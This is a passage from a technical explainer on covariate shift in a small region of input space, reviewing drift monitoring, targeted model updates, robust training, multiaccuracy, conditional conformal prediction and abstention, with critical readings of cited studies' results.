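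If inputs from a branch's region become more common but do not otherwise change, as when the clinic sees more patients with the rare disease, the error rate inside the branch stays the same, so the branch's monitor does not react.

Adaptive random forests, which Gomes and colleagues introduced in 2017, give each tree its own warning and drift monitors and replace only the trees that are failing. This approach is only partly local, because each tree covers the entire input space and a change in a small region still has little effect on the tree's total error.

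### A comparison on five datasets

Cabrera Martin and colleagues tested whether monitoring by region improves updates. They used three classification datasets (census respondents, wines and breast tumours) and two that require predicting a number (aircraft wing noise and superconductors). They divided each dataset into five clusters with k-means, then fed the model blocks of records from one cluster at a time, rotating through the clusters. The order depended only on the inputs, so the resulting change is covariate shift.

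The main strategies were as follows.

- No retraining: the model learns from the first batch only.
- Sliding window: the model retrains after every batch, on at most the latest 1,500 examples.
- One monitor: ADWIN follows the overall error, and an alarm retrains the model on the current batch.
- One monitor per cluster: an alarm in any cluster retrains the whole model on the current and previous batches.

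Two further strategies assigned monitors to groups of features. Every monitor received the same overall errors, so, as expected, the results of both strategies almost always matched those of the single monitor.

The table shows results for a random forest. Effort is the total number of examples used in retraining.

| Strategy | Census: accuracy | Census: retrainings (effort) | Wine: accuracy | Wine: retrainings (effort) |
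|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 79.4% | 0 | 55.0% | 0 |
| Sliding window | 84.1% | 14 (20,500) | 59.8% | 10 (13,947) |
| One monitor | 83.9% | 3 (3,000) | 52.4% | 3 (1,947) |
| One monitor per cluster | 84.4% | 4 (8,700) | 57.6% | 1 (1,298) |

The random forest averaged 80.5% accuracy across the three classification datasets with the sliding window, 78.6% with a monitor per cluster, 77.0% with one monitor and 75.4% without retraining. Of the ten classifiers with complete results, nine did better with the sliding window than with the cluster monitors, and seven did better with the cluster monitors than with the single monitor.

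According to the abstract, cluster monitoring cuts retraining effort by up to 75%. This matches the census result for the adaptive random forest, which used 5,100 examples with cluster monitoring and 20,500 with the sliding window. But the single monitor used only 3,000, so the saving comes from retraining only after an alarm, not from monitoring each cluster separately. Cluster monitoring saved nothing on the superconductor data, where the random forest retrained 13 times on 26,000 examples, compared with 20,500 for the sliding window, and its predictions were slightly worse.

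The study detects changes locally, but an alarm in one cluster changes the model everywhere, so the study is weaker evidence about local updating than its title suggests. The cluster strategy also retrains on two batches, while the single monitor uses one, so its advantage may come from the extra data.

The artificial shifts show how each strategy handles abrupt changes at known times. They reveal little about small regions, because one cluster at a time supplies all the inputs. They are also an odd test for cluster monitors. If the monitors' clusters matched the true regions and the model stayed fixed, the expected error within each cluster would never change, and the monitors would have nothing to detect. But the researchers fitted the monitors' clusters only to the first batch, which came from a single region. Each monitor therefore later receives a changing mixture of inputs, which can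 trigger alarms.

None of the strategies kept all the old examples, although their labels were still valid and the same clusters kept coming back. The sliding window's success is therefore not evidence for discarding old data under covariate shift. The results also come from single runs in which the correct labels arrived right after each batch.

### An update limited to one subgroup

Singh and colleagues restricted an update to a subgroup. They trained a neural network on 3,166 census records from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to 12,000 records from Louisiana, where accuracy fell by 13.7 points. Using SHIFT, they found subgroups harmed by changed inputs and by changed labels, so this is not a pure case of covariate shift. They identified demographic variables as a possible explanation for both.

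The general update retrained the model for everyone with all 34 variables. The targeted update changed the model only for the subgroup and the demographic variables that SHIFT had found. The table shows AUROC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original did badly | Subgroup where the general update did badly |
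|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | not reported |
| General update | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

The targeted update did best in every column, but its intervals overlap with those of the general update throughout. In the last column, the intervals are so wide that either model could be close to guessing. Singh and colleagues say that general updates inadvertently worsened performance in other subgroups, but the table does not show by how much because it has no figure for the original model there. The comparison is also lopsided because the table has no column for a subgroup where the targeted update did badly.

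The two updates differ in both the variables they use and the people they affect. A third update, which retrained the model for everyone but only on employment variables, also reached 73.0 overall. No update for everyone used the demographic variables alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right people and how much from choosing the right variables. The affected group, which SHIFT flagged for changed labels, was also large, at 50.6% of the Louisiana data.

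### What a local update costs

A model trained only on the region has few labels to learn from. Suppose its error follows the earlier learning curve, which gives 30% error with 100 examples. If the existing classifier is wrong on 30% of the clinic's patients with the rare disease, the local model needs more than 100 labels from those patients to do better. If they make up 2% of all patients, finding 100 of them by labelling patients at random takes about 5,000 labels. Starting from the general model and adjusting only a few of its parameters should require fewer labels.

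Monitors can also have too few labels. In the comparison by Cabrera Martin and colleagues, the breast tumour data had 569 records, or about 114 for each of the five cluster monitors. With 50 results on each side of a change, the basic ADWIN test detects the change only if the error rate moves by about 42 percentage points, compared with 21 for 250 results on each side. The cluster monitors never raised an alarm, so the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree was not retrained and its accuracy stayed at 35.3%. One monitor for all the data led to two updates and an accuracy of 62.3%, and the sliding window reached 85.6%.

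Errors in the region's boundary can cancel the benefit of a local update. Suppose the affected group has 200 patients, and a local model would lower their error rate from 30% to 20%. The team draws the boundary badly, so it includes only 150 of them, along with 100 other patients. For those 100, the general model's error rate is 5% and the local model's is 20%. Across all 300 patients, there are 65 errors both before and after the update. With the correct boundary, there would be 45.

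The boundary of the updated region can also separate people who are nearly alike. If a clinic uses a local model only for patients under 60, a patient can get a different diagnosis on their sixtieth birthday with no change in their health. The general model might give a 40% probability of disease and the local one 60%, on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. Blending the two models over a range of ages makes the change gradual, but it alters predictions for some people outside the region.

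Local updates become harder to manage as they accumulate. Five overlapping updates can combine in up to 32 ways, and the team has to decide which takes precedence where they conflict. Each update needs its own test data, and a later change to the general model can make any of them unnecessary or harmful. Eventually it is easier to retrain once on all the valid data and test the result separately in each region.

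### Choosing a response on a budget

Updating the model is not always the best response. If garden furniture reviews cause extra errors every spring, an updated model might not be ready until the season is ending. In the hospital readmission case that Singh and colleagues studied, the useful fix was to compute the number of emergency visits correctly rather than retrain the model.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a decision under a budget. Its system, Drift2Act, compares recent inputs with a reference set and estimates the probabilities of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift and drift in a subgroup. It then weighs the expected benefit of each action against its cost. In the paper's units, a label costs 0.05, recalibration 0.2, abstaining 0.3, adapting the model to unlabelled inputs 1, returning to an earlier version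 1.5, and retraining 12, the same as 240 labels.

The evidence for the expected benefits comes from simulated shifts. The subgroup simulations changed the images in a minority of the data, typically 15%, but not the labels, so they are close to local covariate shift.

| Reduction in overall error | Adapt without labels | Request labels | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift across all inputs | 7.0 points | 2.5 points | 8.5 points |
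| Drift in a subgroup | 3.5 points | 8.5 points | 9.5 points |

Labels help much more when the drift is in a subgroup. Adapting without labels makes the model more confident about recent inputs, most of which come from outside the subgroup. If the model is confidently wrong inside the subgroup, adaptation can reinforce the mistake. The benefits also depend on the subgroup's size, so a controller that uses these figures would overestimate what retraining achieves in a region with 2% of inputs.

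Drift2Act also labels a random sample of recent inputs to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is at most 20%, it chooses among the actions that need fewer resources. If the bound is higher, it abstains on selected inputs and passes them to a fallback such as human review, then schedules either a rollback to an earlier version or retraining. The table shows results on tissue images from a sequence of hospitals.

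| Policy | Total cost | Steps with error above 20% | Steps to recover | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Abstain when unsure | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Adapt constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |

These results contradict the paper's own definitions. Recovery time counts the steps until the error is back to 20% or less, so a recovery of 62 steps implies at least 62 steps above 20%, not zero. The reported 10% rate of unnecessary interventions is also inconsistent with the paper's bound. The system requests at most 64 labels at a time, which gives a margin of about 30 points by the paper's formula. The bound would then exceed 20% even if all 64 predictions were correct, so the system would always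 abstain. Lamaakal and colleagues frame the decision in a useful way, but their numbers are weak evidence that the controller works.

Another weakness of the bound for a local shift is that it covers average error, which a small region barely affects. Lamaakal and colleagues allow for sampling labels separately within each slice, which fixes this but requires more labels.

When the region is known, abstaining only there can cause little disruption. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, 200 now get a wrong answer 60% of the time. Sending those 200 to a specialist would prevent up to 120 wrong diagnoses without affecting the other 9,800 patients. The specialist's diagnoses would also provide labels from the shifted region. On the earlier learning curve, a local model trained on those 200 labels would have an error rate of about 24%, much better than 60% but still well above the classifier's 5%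 there before the shift. The clinic would therefore have reason to keep referring these patients while it collects more labels.

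## Can a classifier be prepared for a local shift that nobody has foreseen?

A developer can prepare a classifier for a shift towards kinds of input already in the source data, without knowing which kind will become more common. No training method can guarantee accuracy on kinds of input missing from the source data, and the safest option for those is often to make no prediction.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

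Instead of guessing which region will grow, one can ask how high the average error could be on any subpopulation that holds at least a fraction a of the source inputs. The answer, W_a, is the average of r(x) over the worst fraction a of inputs. An equivalent formula, which the theory of financial risk also uses, is

W_a = minimum over η of [η + (1/a) × average of max(r(x) − η, 0)].

Suppose r(x) is 2% on 95% of inputs and 50% on the rest. The mean error is then 4.4%. The worst 10% of inputs consists of all the inputs with 50% error and an equal number with 2% error, so their average error is 26%. The formula gives the same result when η is 2%, because 2% + 10 × 0.05 × 48% = 26%.

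W_a is also an upper limit on the overall error after any covariate shift that makes no input more than 1/a times as common. When the clinic's patients with the rare disease grow from 2% to 6%, the density ratio w is at most 3, so a is ⅓. If the error rate is 30% for these patients and 5% for the others, W_a is 5% + 3 × 0.02 × 25% = 6.5%, which is exactly the overall error after the shift. The clinic could have calculated this limit without knowing which group would grow. The limit does not apply if patients of an entirely new kind arrive, because w then has no finite value.

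### Training for the worst case

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the average loss. This is difficult because most inputs have only one label, which shows whether the model was wrong once but not how often it would be wrong on that input. Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes gradually between similar inputs, so they can use neighbouring examples in place of repeated labels.

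A simpler method uses the worst fraction a of individual losses, but noisy labels distort it. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random everywhere. The best classifier then has an r(x) of 10% at every point, so W_a is 10% for any a. But the worst tenth of individual examples are the mislabeled ones, on which the classifier's error is 100%. Training would therefore concentrate on examples that provide no useful information.

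Smoothing over neighbours matters even when labels contain no noise, because r(x) is then either 0 or 1 and W_a is the overall error divided by a, up to a maximum of 100%. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. Choosing by worst-case error gives a different classifier only if one averages errors over neighbourhoods or groups, or uses a loss that measures more than whether a prediction is right or wrong.

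Duchi and colleagues used 1,989 individual ratings to test how well their method predicts how similar people find two words. All the models had a low average error. On the hardest 5% of word pairs, ordinary training did little better than guessing. The method based on individual losses cut the error there by nearly half, and the smoothed method lowered it further.

The gains were smaller on records of whether convicted people reoffended. Duchi and colleagues compared error rates for people with and without each of seven attributes, such as being female or Black, and recorded the higher rate in each pair. With ordinary training, these higher rates ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. The method based on individual losses raised them by 1 to 11 percentage points. The smoothed method, with its better setting, lowered six of them by 1.1 to 2.6 points and left the seventh about the same. These data may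 also involve concept shift, because unrecorded circumstances such as income can affect reoffending and differ between groups.

### What robust training costs

Protecting a rare group can lower accuracy for everyone else. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulated a group that grew from 5% of the training data to 20% of the test data. With some settings, robust models ranked survival times more accurately in the worst-off group but less accurately overall.

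Robust training can also focus on regions where the error cannot be reduced. If the labels of the hard 5% in the first example are decided by fair coin flips, no classifier can bring the average error of the worst 10% below 25%. Smoothing over neighbours does not help, because the entire region is noisy. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subpopulations, notes that the best achievable performance differs between groups, which makes "worst case" hard to define.

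The theory also requires a lot of data. In the version that Duchi and colleagues mostly use, the guarantee tightens as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the remaining gap therefore takes 2,048 times as many examples. In their simulations with up to ten features, though, the method clearly beat ordinary training once it had about 500 examples.

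### Measuring the worst case before deployment

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates W_a for a model that is already trained. The user chooses the attributes that may define a subpopulation, such as age and race. The method uses one part of the data to learn to predict the model's loss from these attributes, and the rest to estimate the average loss over the worst fraction a.

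They also propose a certificate, the smallest a at which W_a is still acceptable. If the clinic accepts an error of 10%, the certificate in the first example is 30%, the solution of 2% + 2.4%/a = 10%. Every subpopulation with at least 30% of the inputs has an error of at most 10%, and so does the whole target population if no input becomes more than 3.3 times as common. A smaller certificate is better because the error limit also holds for smaller subpopulations.

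One of their tests involved predicting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The squared error on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average. A plain linear model did about as well on those patients as random forests and boosted trees.

Li and colleagues also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images. All four were about 60% accurate on images taken up to 2013, the only images used to estimate W_a. The CLIP-based model, which started from a network trained on 400 million captioned images, had the lowest worst-case loss. It also did best on later images, especially those from Africa.

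| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

Someone choosing by average loss would have picked the third model, which had the lowest accuracy overall and tied for the lowest in Africa. The shift is real and the prediction is useful, though the evidence comes from one dataset and four models. The measure helped to choose a model, but even the best one was wrong on most African images.

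### Do methods for unknown groups beat ordinary training?

Until recently, a classifier mostly could not be prepared for a local shift that nobody had foreseen. In the 2021 comparison on patients, no approach consistently improved on ordinary training with all the data. Simple changes, such as sampling the groups equally or selecting the model that did best on its worst group, typically did better than robust training.

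The strength of the baseline matters too. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists worst-group accuracy on nine datasets for two versions of ordinary training. The stronger version averages 67.7% and the weaker one 60.0%, a gain of nearly 8 points without any robust method. Many methods for unknown groups also use some information about known groups. In the benchmarks that *ProME* (2026) uses, the training data has no group labels, but the validation data for choosing the final model does.

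Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, use no group labels for either purpose. They start from TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts the label of a new table row by comparing it with labelled rows. Their method, DR-TFM, clusters the training rows within each class and treats the clusters as groups. It then adjusts 0.016% of the network's parameters to reduce the loss of the worst group. These parameters control how much attention the network gives each labelled row when it predicts a new row's label. In a simulation, the median share of attention given to labelled rows from the new row's own group rose from 23% to 56% after the adjustment, for new rows from two rare groups.

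The table shows accuracy on five standard datasets and on three tests in which a model trained on incomes in one US state made predictions in another. GEORGE also clusters examples within each class, LSR reweights examples by their estimated density, and SPARE infers groups from the early stages of training. The second version of DR-TFM trains against mixtures of predictions based on different subsets of the data.

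| Method | Five datasets: average group | Five datasets: worst group | State to state: average group | State to state: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% | 78.2% | 64.3% |
| TabPFN | 73.8% | 47.9% | 78.2% | 64.2% |
| GEORGE | 72.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.9% |
| LSR | 70.8% | 51.7% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| SPARE | 70.0% | 52.0% | 72.6% | 63.4% |
| DR-TFM, clusters | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
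| DR-TFM, mixtures | 79.1% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 71.9% |

DR-TFM is clearly ahead on average, but its gain over TabPFN shrinks from more than 20 points to between 4 and 8 on the state-to-state tests, which involve a real change of population. Four of the five earlier robust methods did worse than XGBoost on these tests. DR-TFM had lower worst-group accuracy than TabPFN whenever the training data came from Massachusetts. Within that state, TabPFN reached 77.0%, while the two versions of DR-TFM reached 70.9% and 72.8%.

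These results are only indirect evidence about covariate shift, because each group combines an attribute with a label, such as women with high incomes. If 10% of people have high incomes and a classifier predicts a low income for everyone, it is right 90% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. A method can therefore gain a lot on this measure just by predicting the rarer class more often. Clustering within each class encourages that, so some of the 20-point gain probably comes from balancing the classes. The average also counts small groups as much as large ones, so it does not show the loss in overall accuracy.

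### Keeping averages right in every region on a list

Another approach gives up on protecting every subpopulation and guarantees something for a chosen collection. Let s(x) be the predicted probability of a positive label, and let C be a collection of functions of the input, such as one that equals 1 inside a region and 0 outside. The predictor is multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

|average of c(x)(y − s(x)) over the source| ≤ α,

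where y is 1 for positive labels and 0 for negative ones. An algorithm finds a function in C that violates the condition, corrects the predictions accordingly and repeats until no violation is left. It needs only labelled source data.

The protection against covariate shift follows directly. If C contains the density ratio w, weighting by w turns source averages into target averages, so

|average of y over the target − average of s(x) over the target| ≤ α.

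The developer need not know which w will occur, as long as it is in C. But the condition is weaker for small regions. If α is 0.5 percentage points and a region holds 2% of inputs, the average prediction inside it can still be off by 25 percentage points.

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, prove that such a predictor estimates target averages nearly as well as importance weighting, which needs new weights for every target. They trained on one US health survey, where 15-year mortality was 27.7%, and estimated mortality in another, where it was 17.6%. They measured the gap between estimated and true mortality for each of 12 groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. The numbers below are averages of the absolute errors in their results.

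| Method | Average error over 12 groups |
|---|---|
| Source average for the group | 6.5 points |
| One set of weights for everyone | 2.0 points |
| Separate weights for each group | 1.7 points |
| Random forest | 2.1 points |
| Random forest, corrected for multiaccuracy | 1.1 points |

The correction reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups, but some relative errors stayed large. For example, true mortality among people aged 18 to 24 was 2.2%, and the corrected estimate was 1.8 percentage points too high.

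In a second test, on voting, Kim, Kern and colleagues made the shift artificially stronger. Corrections based on decision trees worked when the shift also followed a tree, but left considerable errors when it followed a smooth logistic function. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a broader guarantee that includes concept shift, but explicitly requires the collection to contain every density ratio between target and source, as functions of inputs and labels together. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites Kim, Kern and colleagues and a 2025 study by Ye and Li as evidence that multicalibrated predictors match and often surpass reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

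A multiaccurate predictor can still misclassify inputs, because only its average score in each region has to be right. In a region where half the labels are positive, it could give every positive input a score of 0.1 and every negative one 0.9. Multicalibration is stricter, because it requires the scores to be calibrated within each region. This would fix the problem in the earlier example, where book and electronics reviews with the same score had different chances of being positive.

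Neither condition protects against changes within the regions of the collection. Suppose that half the patients in a region are young, with a 50% chance of a positive label, and half are old, with a 10% chance. A score of 30% for all of them is right on average, and it stays right if the number of patients in the region triples but the age mix doesn't change. If the young become nine-tenths of the region, the true average rises to 46% while the prediction stays at 30%. Adding age groups to the collection would solve this particular problem, but it would require estimating more averages from the same data.

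### Prediction sets that hold in each region

Conformal prediction, used earlier to locate drift, can also return a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual method scores how badly each possible label fits an input and keeps the labels whose scores are below a threshold. It sets a single threshold for all inputs using held-out examples.

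The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If the prediction sets never contain the correct label in a region with 2% of inputs, but contain it 91.8% of the time elsewhere, the overall rate is still 90%. If that region's share of inputs grows to 6%, the rate falls to about 86%.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the threshold vary with the input. For a list of regions, which may overlap, their method achieves the promised 90% in every one of them. For a list of possible density ratios, it achieves 90% after any of the corresponding shifts. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any underlying model. An exact version requires some randomness in the sets. Without it, the rate in a region is at least 90% and exceeds 90% by at most

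number of regions / ((n + 1) × share of the region),

where n is the number of held-out examples. With 20 regions and a share of 2%, that allowance is 1 point for 100,000 examples but 10 points for 10,000, so the sets in a small region may be larger than necessary.

Using data on violent crime in US communities, Gibbs and colleagues required their prediction intervals to contain the true crime rate 90% of the time after reweighting by each of four racial proportions. Their intervals met this target under all four reweightings, whereas the standard method met it only on average. They did not require an exact guarantee for age, and their diagnostic showed that the intervals contained the true rate too seldom in older communities.

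Gibbs and colleagues also tested their method on images of cells from 14 laboratory experiments, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The new images had no record of which experiment they came from, so the method used the predicted probability of each experiment in place of known groups. Its prediction sets contained the correct treatment close to 90% of the time in every experiment and cell type, while the standard method's rate varied widely. But the calibration images came from the same 14 experiments as the test images, so this does not show how the method would perform on a new experiment.

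A longer list can make the results worse. When Gibbs and colleagues added irrelevant features in a simulation, the intervals grew wider and the largest deviation from 90% increased. A guarantee for a region also does not extend to its parts. A rate of 90% could be the average of 82% for the young and 98% for the old in a region with equal numbers of each, and it would fall to 83.6% if the young became nine-tenths of the region. No list can remove this limitation entirely, because no useful method can guarantee the rate at every input without further assumptions.

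### Declining to predict

A prediction set that contains every label means only that the classifier could not rule out any label. A selective classifier makes this explicit by declining to answer. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) defines it as a predictor paired with a selector that determines whether to answer. In the first example, declining to answer on the hard 5% of inputs lowers the error rate on answered inputs from 4.4% to 2%.

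*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) explains when a classifier needs to be able to abstain. If the density ratio never exceeds some number B, the target error is at most B times the source error, so better training is enough. If the ratio has no upper bound, nothing can guarantee accuracy on the new inputs, and the classifier needs the option to abstain.

In the threshold example, if there are no source examples below −3, a rule that labels that stretch positive and a rule that labels it negative both fit the data perfectly. The 2021 method considers every rule in a chosen family that fits the training data, and chooses where to abstain to minimize the worst-case loss, given that any of these rules could be correct. Each abstention adds a fixed amount to the loss. Abstaining wherever two of the rules disagree would be too cautious, because with a flexible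 family that can mean abstaining on every new input, even without a shift.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for some basic families of classifiers, including those with a single flat boundary. The algorithms aim to make few errors when they answer on target data and to abstain rarely on fresh source data. There is less evidence from practice. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls covariate shift an underexplored challenge for selective classification. Its example is a global shift, in which a model trained on photographs of cats is given paintings of cats.

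Requiring a classifier to abstain rarely on source data does little to protect a small group from being refused. If a region holds 1% of source inputs, a classifier can refuse every one of them and still answer 99% of the time. When the region grows to 5%, there are five times as many refusals, all for the same kind of people. Referring them to a specialist, as in the clinic example, helps only if the specialist has time for the extra referrals. If nobody takes over, the reported error rate looks excellent because it leaves out the people whom the classifier serves worst.
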